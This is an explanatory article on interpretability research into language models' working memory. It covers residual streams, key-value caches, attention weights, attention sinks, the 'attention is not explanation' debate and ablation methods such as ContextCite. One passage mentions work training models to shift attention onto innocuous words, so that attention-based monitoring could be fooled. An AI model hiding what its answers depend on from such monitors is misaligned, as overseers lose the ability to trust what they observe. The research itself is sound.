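# Observing what an AI system holds in working memory and attends to

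## Where a language model keeps what it is working with

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A program picks one piece, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this a few hundred times to produce an answer or an essay. Each run involves billions of arithmetic operations. Their intermediate results are ordinary numbers in a computer's memory, and anyone who runs the model on their own machines can copy them. Working out what the numbers stand for is harder, and is the aim of interpretability research. Part of that field studies the model's working memory: which earlier words the network can still use, which concepts its internal state represents, and which of these the next word depends on.

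Working memory is a term from psychology. Applied to a language model, it means whatever the network can draw on while it produces the current piece of text. It excludes what the model learned in training, which is stored in the weights, the numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

### From a word to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, it looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. In Gemma 3-4B, a small model from Google, this vector has 2,560 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (34 in Gemma 3-4B), each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately.

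Much later work builds on the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each of a layer's two parts computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. This vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

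Information that one layer writes to the residual stream stays there until another layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by reading in a piece of information and writing out its negative, perhaps to free up space. Space is limited because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

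When a model reads the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the vector for the last token, "is", encodes little more than the token's identity at the bottom of the stack. A model that stopped there could only guess from the words that usually follow "is". In the layers above, attention copies material from earlier positions into the vector, and the MLPs transform the mixture. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mainly of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that the word "spider" is readable from the residual stream in the middle layers, at the relevant positions, although it appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. Towards the top, the stream comes to represent the next token, and the unembedding gives "8" the highest score.

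### One attention step

The components that do the copying are attention heads, and each layer has several, working in parallel. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query of the current position serves to search, the keys of the earlier positions (and of the current one) serve to match, and the values are the material to copy. To score position $j$, the head takes the dot product of the query $q$ and the key $k_j$, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing, and divides by the square root of their length $d$. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to 1:

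$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39, $e^1$ is about 2.72 and $e^0$ is 1, for a total of about 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values were the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head would compute their weighted average, about (0.76, 0.33), and a final matrix would write it into the residual stream of the current position.

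The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights. No weight reaches zero, so every position in the head's reach receives some attention, and "the model attended to this word" is always a matter of degree. The weights determine only which positions the head takes information from. What it takes depends on the value and output matrices, so we can't tell from a weight of 0.67 on the word "webs" what the head copied from there. It may well have copied more than the word, because by the time a layer computes a value at that position, earlier layers have already mixed in information from the words before it. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) explains this in a study of models that see only a window of recent text.

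### Three stores and their limits

When the program appends a new token, every head needs the keys and values of all earlier positions again. Heads don't attend to later positions, so the new token doesn't change those keys and values, and the program saves them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *Cartridges* (2025) describes how the cache fills in two phases. The network first processes the whole prompt and computes the cache for it, then generates the response token by token, adding an entry each time.

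The cached entries are large. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate that a single token's entry in Gemma 3-4B takes up 139,264 bytes, or 136 KB. The model has 34 layers, each storing 4 keys and 4 values per token, and each key or value consists of 256 numbers of 2 bytes each. They also point out that all these numbers can be computed from the residual stream by fixed arithmetic. When they threw the cache away and recomputed it, six models produced exactly the same tokens as before. So a cached entry adds no information to the residual stream at that position, but puts what is there into a form that heads can match and copy.

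| Store | What it holds | How long it lasts | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | The prompt, any documents, and the model's own output so far, including reasoning it has written out | As long as the software keeps supplying it | The context window, the largest number of tokens the model accepts |
| Key-value cache | Keys and values for every earlier position, layer by layer | As long as the text does, unless the software drops entries to save space | Hardware memory, which it fills in proportion to the length of the text |
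| Residual stream at the current position | One vector, the sum of what the layers have written | One pass through the layers | A fixed number of dimensions |

By default, the cache does not outlast a session unless someone saves it and loads it again. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, uses persistence beyond a session to separate long-term memory from working memory. The context window limits how much text a user can put in. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this limit from the number of facts of the kind "this belongs to that" a model can then recall. Models with long windows often fail to exploit them, according to another survey, *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026).

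Written reasoning, or chain of thought, helps a model get round a limit of the residual stream. Later positions can use a result that layer 30 computes at one position only from layer 31 upwards, which in a 34-layer model leaves few layers to work on it. If the model writes the result down as a token, the token enters at the bottom and the whole stack can process it. This compresses the result, since a vector of thousands of numbers is reduced to the choice of one token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers some evidence that models use written reasoning in this way. It reports that suppressing the most prominent readable concepts in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 harmed performance on mathematics word problems considerably less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This is what one would expect if the written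 steps were carrying intermediate results that the residual stream otherwise has to hold.

### The comparison with human working memory

In cognitive science, working memory is a limited-capacity mechanism that selects, maintains and transforms what a task needs at the moment. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) quotes this definition and argues that a context window does none of these things because it is a passive, read-only buffer. The objection is fair for the window itself, and it shows how loosely the psychological term fits.

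Language models and human readers differ most in their access to earlier text. Readers forget the wording as they go and have no complete record to return to unless the page is in front of them, whereas a transformer keeps one. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) stresses that a transformer's representations of earlier words do not decay with time, across windows that can run to millions of words. It cites comparisons on texts with repeated passages, where language models gave the repeated words probabilities near one. People predicted the same words less accurately, and they did not speed up on the second reading as much as verbatim memory would have allowed. The context and its cache are therefore more like a book open on the desk than anything a person holds in mind. The residual stream at the current position is a closer counterpart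 to human working memory, with readable contents on the order of tens of concepts at once.

The contrast between people and language models is not absolute. Some accounts of human working memory hold that people store items in temporary changes to their synapses, without sustained firing, and reactivate them on a cue. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares this to attention. In the language model Gemma 3-4B, only five of the 34 layers attend to the whole text, while the other 29 attend to a sliding window of recent tokens. Access to the full text also doesn't guarantee good recall. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave 15 models a classic human memory test with the entire sequence in view, and they got worse as the load grew, as people do.

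### Models with a memory of fixed size

Recurrent and state-space models keep a state $S$ of fixed size instead of the growing cache. They update it in place with each token, $S_t = A_t(S_{t-1}) + B_t$, where $A_t$ fades or partly erases the old state and $B_t$ writes in the new token. This state is a running summary with no separate entry for each earlier word that a head could look up, as *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) notes. *Repeat After Me* (2024) proves that such a model cannot copy arbitrary text unless its state grows in proportion to the length of the text. Many recent systems combine fixed-state layers with attention layers. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, by the count in *HYPIC* (2026), 30 of the 40 layers hold a fixed state of 1 MiB each, whereas an ordinary attention layer would need 256 MiB for a text of 128,000 tokens. Methods that read attention weights cannot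 be used on those 30 layers.

### Available, attended, active, used

A model can "have something in mind" in several senses, which the sentence about the animal that spins webs illustrates. Content is *available* if the model can retrieve it. At the token "is", every earlier word of the sentence is available because its keys and values are in the cache. Content is *attended* if it receives attention weight, as when a head at "is" puts, say, 0.67 of its weight on "webs". Content is *active* if someone can read it from the current activation, as with "spider" in the middle layers. A readout is any procedure that makes an activation or attention pattern readable.

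Finally, a content is *used* if changing it changes the output as its meaning predicts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports such a test on this sentence. When the experimenters replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" partway through the computation, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. The change has to fit the meaning because a crude enough edit will change almost any output. If the answer had become "blue", the experiment would have shown only that the edit damaged the computation.

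A model can keep an instruction in memory and be able to report it, yet not follow it. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave two hybrid models an instruction such as "Answer only in French", then erased the fixed-size state and kept the key-value cache. When asked which language they were supposed to answer in, the models replied "French". When asked anything else, they answered in English, and followed the instruction only about 1% of the time. The researchers concede that erasing half of a model's memory puts it in an unnatural condition. But they also combined the cache from one intact context with the state from another, and in at least 99% of cases the answer took its facts from the cache and its language from the state.

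A model can attend to a token without using it, because the attention weight multiplies a value that may contain little of interest, and later layers may not use what the head wrote or may override it. In Gong's memory test, in most cases where the models overlooked a match, the heads that mattered most for the task were attending to the right letter.

A readout of a model's activations can show a word that the model isn't using for its current task, and it can miss information that the model is using. The first case is easy to overlook because a readable word in the middle of a computation looks like a thought. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives examples of both. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" was readable from its activations whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" inside the network changed the answer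 when the model was asked which language the passage was in, or how to say hello in that language. When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. In another task, the model continued a text with lines of a set width. It broke its lines at about the right column, but the readout showed no trace of a character count. The network was using the length of the line in some form that the readout could not detect.

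Researchers call a readout or explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model in fact used. A readout can be accurate and still unfaithful. Gong trained simple classifiers on the models' activations, and they distinguished true matches from near misses almost perfectly, while the models' own answers barely did. The activations contained the information, but the models made little use of it. Written reasoning can also be unfaithful. It stays in the context, where it is available to every later token, and it is far easier to read than a vector, but the answer may not depend on it. Researchers can test this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes to match.

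## Recording attention weights and judging what they show

Attention weights are the easiest part of a model's working memory to record, because the network already computes them and each one corresponds to a word that a person can read. For years, researchers illustrated papers on language processing with attention maps, which are texts or grids shaded by weight. Readers took dark shading on a word to mean that the word was responsible for the output. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether that inference is sound.

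### Making an attention map

The first step is to run the model on the text and save the weights of every head. For a text of $n$ tokens, each head produces an $n \times n$ table in which row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ assigns to positions 1 to $i$. The entries above the diagonal are empty because no position attends to later ones. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 such tables, and for a text of 1,000 tokens they hold about 512 million weights in total. Fast implementations of attention never store the full table, so recording usually requires switching to a slower one.

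The next choice is which row to read. In the sentence about the animal that spins webs, it is the row for "is", because the model predicts "8" at that position. The model computes the row for "8" only in the next run, after the program has already picked the answer.

Many words consist of several tokens, so the weight on a word or phrase is the sum of the weights in its tokens' columns. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models write words that an instruction forbids, locates each phrase by its character offsets and decodes the tokens back into text as a check. Longer phrases tend to get larger sums. If a head spread its weight evenly over 200 tokens, a 40-token question would get 0.2 and a one-token word 0.005, so it helps to compare each sum with the phrase's share of the tokens.

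Some heads' attention weights form recognisable patterns when plotted as a grid with darker cells for larger weights. A stripe just below the diagonal means that each position attends to the one before it. A dark column at the left edge means that nearly every position attends to the first token.

### Choosing the heads

A thousand grids per prompt are too many to inspect one by one, but averaging them hides the heads that matter most. Suppose one head in a layer of 32 puts 0.9 of its weight on "webs" and the other 31 each put 0.01 there. The average is 0.038, which looks negligible.

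Some attention heads specialise in copying from earlier text. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", an induction head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally", which followed the first "Aunt", and copies it as the prediction for the next token. Retrieval heads copy a requested detail from far back in a long text. Researchers can identify both kinds by their attention patterns. To find induction heads, they commonly feed the model a string of random tokens twice and measure how much weight each head puts, during the second copy, on the token that followed the current one in the first. To find retrieval heads, they plant a fact in a long document, ask the model for it, and count how often a head's largest weight falls on the token the model is copying.

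A head that passes such a test may do something else on other text. For this reason, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that their labels for heads describe a role on one prompt, and that they don't expect the heads to play only that role elsewhere. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *HeadVis* with an interactive tool for investigating heads, modelled on tools that show how a single unit behaves across the full range of a model's data. A single head is also not always the right unit to study. A substitute for attention layers described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research outlet, gives each learned feature its own weighted mix of several heads' patterns.

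### Attention sinks

In many heads, the largest weight, often close to 1, falls on the first token whatever the text is about. This token is usually a marker that opens every text, so it contains no information about any particular one. Researchers call this token an attention sink. Treating weights as a measure of importance would wrongly rank the marker as the most important token in the document.

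This happens because softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1. A head with nothing to contribute must still attend to something, so it needs a position that adds little to the residual stream. One documented case is the apostrophe head in Google's Gemma 7B, which becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the opening marker. Another head, in Meta's Llama 2-7B, attends in varied patterns on computer code but concentrates on the first token on Wikipedia text.

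Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that this is unavoidable for one simple task. The input is an opening marker followed by tokens with random content, one of which is a trigger. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker, and at every other position it has to output zero. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, a model with a single layer of softmax attention that performs the task accurately enough puts at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention weight on the opening marker at all non-trigger positions, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

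The proof goes by contradiction. Suppose that at some non-trigger position the head puts a sizeable share of its weight on an ordinary token. The output there has to be almost zero, so that token's value vector must be almost zero too. (Value vectors could cancel out, but Ran-Milo excludes this by reducing the problem to very short texts.) But the head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where its output must include the token in the average. Two texts that differ only in that token would then get almost the same output, although their correct answers are clearly different.

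If softmax causes the sink, a head that doesn't use softmax shouldn't need one. Ran-Milo replaced softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, and constructed a model that solves the task perfectly with no weight on the marker at non-trigger positions. On sequences of 16 tokens, trained softmax models put nearly all their weight on the marker at non-trigger positions, averaged over 1,000 test examples, while trained ReLU models put almost none there.

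The theorem is much weaker for models with several layers. It guarantees a sink at one or more positions in at least one layer, but doesn't identify the layer. A trained model with 4 layers of 4 heads each contained a head with no sink. The theorems also cover only attention layers, on an artificial task. They make it likely that many sinks in large language models work as off-switches, but other causes may contribute.

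In an attention map, it is better to leave the first column out of the colour scale and keep the original numbers than to delete the column and rescale the rest, which can mislead badly. Suppose a head that is nearly off puts 0.9 on the first token, 0.08 on "webs" and 0.02 on everything else. After rescaling, "webs" has 0.8 and the head seems to attend strongly to it. Deleting the sink from the model itself is worse. Ran-Milo cites work by Xiao and colleagues in which dropping the first tokens from the key-value cache caused a catastrophic loss of performance. The model therefore depends on the sink, although not for the token's meaning.

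### Weighing what a head copies

An attention sink is an extreme case of a large weight on a small value vector. The general correction is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this in 2020, and *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared it with eight other methods.

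Suppose a head at "is" puts 0.67 of its weight on "webs" and 0.24 on "animal". If the value vector at "webs" has length 0.1 and the one at "animal" has length 2, the contributions are 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.067 and 0.24 × 2 = 0.48, so "animal" contributes about seven times as much despite its lower weight. To be comparable between heads, the lengths should be measured after the output matrix is applied, since the resulting vectors are what enter the residual stream. Multiplying by length also reduces the measured contribution of sinks, whose value vectors must be short for them to work as off-switches.

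A vector's length doesn't indicate its direction. Two contributions of length 0.48 cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a long vector may point in a direction that no later layer uses.

The correction also doesn't undo the mixing of earlier words into each position. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, identify the same problem in recurrent networks, where every word's vector depends on the whole sentence, so a weight applies to the word in context rather than to the word alone. One remedy they tried was adding the word's original embedding back to its vector. Transformers already do this through the residual stream, and the mixing still happens.

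Attention rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema, traces the weights back through this mixing to the input tokens. It takes three steps:

1. In each layer, average the heads to get one table.
2. Average that table with one in which every position gives weight 1 to itself. This stands for the residual stream.
3. Multiply the tables of successive layers, from the top down to the input.

In the lower layer of a two-layer example, "webs" attends to "spins" with 0.6 and to itself with 0.4, and "is" attends only to itself. After step 2, "webs" consists of 0.3 "spins" and 0.7 "webs". In the upper layer, "is" attends to "webs" with 0.8 and to itself with 0.2, which step 2 turns into 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying the shares across the layers shows what "is" consists of after the upper layer: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 "webs", 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 "spins" and 0.6 "is". So "spins" gets a share although "is" never attended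 to it.

Rollout relies on strong assumptions to do this. It averages over heads, which has the drawback already described, gives the residual stream and the attention output equal weight in every layer, and ignores both the value vectors and the MLPs. It therefore gives a rough account of where information could have come from.

### Why a head attended where it did

None of these corrections explains why a head attends to one token rather than another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An attention map would show heads at the second "Aunt" attending to "Sally", but Kamath and colleagues point out that this isn't a useful explanation, because it doesn't show why they attended to that token and no other.

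Their method, query-key attribution, uses the fact that the score is a product of two residual streams. Let $x$ be the stream at the current position and $y$ the stream at an earlier one. Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d}$, the score is $x^\top W y$, where $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many features of which few are active at a time, rewrites $x$ as a sum of features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and $y$ as a sum of features $g_j$ with strengths $b_j$. Multiplying out gives

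$$x^\top W y \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \left(f_i^\top W g_j\right)$$

plus terms for constants and for whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and the researcher sorts the pairs by size and reads the top of the list.

The list suggested that the heads that carry "Sally" forward run two overlapping searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had already moved the information that Sally is an aunt to the token "Sally" by matching first names with the titles that precede them. So the attention at the second "Aunt" depends on an earlier attention step at "Sally", which an attention map of the last row doesn't show.

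A second quantity, the head loading, measures how much each head contributed to the link between two features. It is the product of the two features' strengths, the attention weight, and the degree to which the copied vector points towards the target feature. Unlike the value-length correction, it accounts for the vector's direction, and it can be negative.

Kamath and colleagues then tested the account. They removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" in the heads with high loadings (between 3% and 10% of all heads), leaving the rest of those keys unchanged. The model stopped copying and predicted generic names for aunts. When they also froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when a head stops attending. If so, an experimenter who disables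 a single head and sees no change can't conclude that the head was doing nothing.

The method has also revealed mechanisms its developers did not expect. They asked the model whether a banana is yellow and found one group of heads that attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another that did so when they clashed. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the heads' queries moved the attention and changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads appeared to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

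Query-key attribution explains attention scores, but a position's weight also depends on the scores of other positions. A position may get a high weight because the others scored low, and so far a person has to find such cases by hand. The analysis of the "Sally" example left out the effect of position, although a head that finds two aunts in a text may need to prefer the more recent one. The method also requires a trained autoencoder at every layer, and the autoencoders' errors can hide the inputs one is looking for. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers traced the answer to a "correct answer" feature but could not establish how the model had computed it.

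### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument about attention maps began before large language models were common, with networks of a different design. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a classifier turns the average into an answer, such as whether a film review is positive.

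They reasoned that if the weights explain the answer, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used two such measures, the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with the input word) and the change in the output after deleting the word. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and deletion. On messages about hockey or baseball, τ between attention and gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. It rose to about 0.65 on both tasks when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, which suggests that agreement was low because the recurrent network mixes information between words.

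Jain and Wallace also changed the weights directly. They shuffled them 100 times for each text, and in many cases the output barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that kept the output within 0.01 of the original. In one negative review, the model had attended to "waste", and they found weights that favoured "was" instead and gave the same prediction. They argued that both words can't be the reason for it. The main exceptions were hospital records of diabetic patients, where a few telling words determine the answer and changing the weights did change it.

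Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for a new set for each text. An average film review has 179 words, so the search could adjust about 179 weights to match a single output number, which left it enormous freedom. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one explanation.

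They also tested whether the tasks needed attention. Forcing equal weights on every word lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball messages. They dropped both datasets, because shuffling a model's attention weights proves little if the model does as well without attention. The score fell more on the diabetes records, from 0.775 to 0.706.

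Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained a whole model to imitate the original's answers while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews it scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and the average distance between the two sets of weights was 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69. So a real model can reach the same answers with quite different attention, and they concede that this should give pause to anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from the weights.

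The most telling experiment in "Attention is not not Explanation" used the attention weights from one network in another. The second network processed each word separately and had to combine the words using the first network's weights.

| Source of the weights (F1 score) | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
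| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitator trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better than the ones the simple network learned on its own, and in three of the four tasks they were much better than the imitator's. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter, but this does not show that the LSTM relied on those words.

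In 2019, Serrano and Smith removed tokens from the attention step by setting their weights to zero, and concluded that a large weight doesn't reliably indicate a large effect on the output. Zhong, Shao and McKeown found in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) that they could make the weights more reliable by training attention on words that human annotators had marked as reasons. But Tutek and Šnajder cite work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to direct attention away from chosen words without losing accuracy. This should worry anyone who plans to monitor a model by its attention, since the attention could fall on innocuous words while the answer depends on others.

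Liu and colleagues tested whether a heavily weighted word supports the model's answer or counts against it, which earlier work had missed. In a restaurant review with both "good service" and "horrible garbage", a model that answers "negative" may give weight to both phrases, even though "good service" counts against that answer. The faithfulness violation test removes the token with the largest weight and records a violation if the model becomes more confident in its answer. Raw attention failed on 31% of Yelp reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. When they multiplied each weight by its gradient, which shows whether more weight on that token would raise or lower the output, the failures fell to 2%, 3% and 6%.

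Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish support for an answer from opposition to it. People still read attention maps as lists of reasons for an answer, but according to these figures, the top item is a reason against it in roughly a third of cases. Weighting by the length of the value vector did about as badly as raw attention, since lengths are never negative either.

### What carries over to language models

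The correlations from 2019 come from small recurrent classifiers with one attention layer just before the output, so they don't establish facts about language models. The shuffling results don't transfer directly either. In a transformer, hundreds of heads write to a residual stream that also bypasses them, so if disturbing one head has little effect, other components may be compensating. Two of the four models that Liu and colleagues used on questions about images were transformers, and both the raw weights and the gradient method performed poorly on them. The gradient method's failure rate was 14 percentage points higher on transformers than on simpler models. In separate tests on text, nearly all methods failed more often as the researchers added layers.

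Different weights can give the same output in transformers too, and this can be proved without experiments. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) builds on a proof that if a text has more tokens than a value vector has entries, infinitely many sets of weights can lead to the same output. For example, suppose four tokens have the values (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 give the average (0.5, 0.5), and so do the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The head's output is the same even though the first set favors the first two tokens and the second set favors the last two. If the weights also have to sum to 1, the tokens must outnumber the entries by more than one. For Gemma 3-4B, whose value vectors have 256 entries, this applies to any text of 258 tokens or more.

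Naim and Asher propose to subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and to use the remainder as the explanation. They report that this made the original and alternative weights from the 2019 dispute identical to within numerical precision. By their account, many of the rival explanations differed only in the part that had no effect. Their claim that the corrected weights are always positive, and so can still be read as shares, is wrong for the four tokens above. The subtraction changes weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.55, −0.05, 0.25 and 0.25, and the output stays at (0.8, 0.2). The correction may still be useful, but readers would have to interpret negative attention weights.

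Tests of raw weights on recent language models are scarce. In one, *Semantic Gravity Wells* gives a model instructions that forbid a particular word, and compares its attention at the moment of decision when it obeyed and when it wrote the word anyway. Where the pull towards the forbidden word was strongest, its mention in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. Attention to the instruction was practically the same in both cases, so these numbers could not have been used to predict a failure. But they are averages over all heads and layers, which would hardly change if only a handful of heads attended quite differently in the failures.

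## Measuring which earlier text the output depends on

The most direct way to test whether an answer depends on a passage is to delete the passage and run the model again. Researchers call this deletion an ablation. The test requires only the model's token probabilities, and it works on documents in a prompt and on reasoning the model has written itself.

Ablation identifies the text that caused a statement, which may differ from the text that supports it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that misreads a document. Nothing in the document supports the resulting false claim, but deleting the misread sentence makes the model less likely to make the claim. A model may also state a fact it learned in training without relying on a document that contains it.

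### Leaving out one sentence at a time

The simplest procedure is to save the model's answer to the full text, delete one sentence from the text, and compute the probability of the same answer given what remains. A program computes this probability by feeding the saved answer back into the model and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. It then restores the sentence and deletes the next one.

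Suppose a user asks where the architect of a museum trained, and three sentences in the document matter:

- A: "Lind studied in Vienna."
- B: "The museum is the work of Mara Lind."
- C: "Lind spent her student years in Vienna."

Given the whole document, the model answers "Vienna" with probability 0.90. Removing B lowers the probability to 0.30 because nothing then connects Lind with the museum, although Vienna is still the only city in the text. Removing A or C alone leaves it at 0.90. The usual score is the drop in log-probability, which is ln 0.90 − ln 0.30 ≈ 1.10 for B and 0 for the other two. By these scores, only B matters, even though the word "Vienna" occurs only in A and C.

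Deleting A and C together shows whether they can stand in for each other. If the probability then falls to 0.05, the log probability drops by about 2.89, much more than when B is deleted. When the joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops, the passages can stand in for each other. When it is smaller than that sum, the answer probably depends on both, because deleting one already makes the answer unlikely and deleting the second lowers its probability little further.

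Nobody knows in advance which sentences to delete together, and trying every pair takes much more computation as the text gets longer. Hotpot QA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, has 42 sentences per question on average, which makes 861 pairs. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, another question set, average about 166 sentences, which makes about 13,700 pairs.

### Random subsets and a linear model

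ContextCite deletes many sentences at once, at random, and works out afterwards how much each one contributed:

1. Split the context into sentences, and save the model's answer to the full text.
2. Draw 32 random subsets of the sentences, keeping each sentence with probability 1/2.
3. For each subset, compute the probability $p$ of the saved answer.
4. Convert $p$ to a logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, whereas logits have no limits, which suits a linear model better.
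5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the sentences present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

With $v_i = 1$ if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The fitting method, LASSO, minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights $|w_i|$. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which suits the data because a statement usually depends on a handful of sentences. This sparsity also means that few runs are enough, because the number of subsets required grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 subsets for a context of 98 sentences.

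The museum example has only eight possible subsets, so all of them can go into the fit:

| Sentences kept | Probability of "Vienna" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| A, B | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| B, C | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| B | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| A, C | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| A | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| none | 0.01 | −4.60 |

Without the penalty, a sentence's weight is the average logit of the four rows that contain it minus the average of the four that don't. This is 0.67 − (−1.55) ≈ 2.22 for A, the same for C, and about 2.70 for B. A and C scored zero when deleted one at a time, but now have weights close to B's because some subsets leave out both.

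A linear model still can't represent the fact that either A or C is enough. It predicts that deleting A alone lowers the probability to 0.71, when it actually stays at 0.90, and that deleting both lowers it to 0.21, when it actually falls to 0.05. Errors like these are a sign of redundancy. To detect them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend leaving a few subsets out of the fit and comparing the model's predictions for those subsets with the actual probabilities. They suspect, but did not test, that their method fails when many sentences contain the same information. The arithmetic supports this, because two copies of a fact are both missing from a quarter of the subsets, but five copies are all missing from only one in 32, so a standard run would include just one such subset on average.

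A near-zero score can have more than one explanation. Llama-3-8B correctly answered that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party, but the highest score of any sentence in the article was 0.04. By comparison, the top score for one sentence of a news summary was 34.3. The model may have learned Askin's party during training, or the article may have mentioned it so often that no single sentence had much effect on the answer. Deleting every mention of the party would help show which explanation is right.

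### How accurate ContextCite is and what it costs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged ContextCite by how far the log-probability of a statement falls when they delete the highest-scoring sentences, and by how well the summed scores rank the effects of new random deletions. They tested it on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. With only 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat leaving out single sentences, attention averaged over all heads, gradients, and similarity of meaning. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

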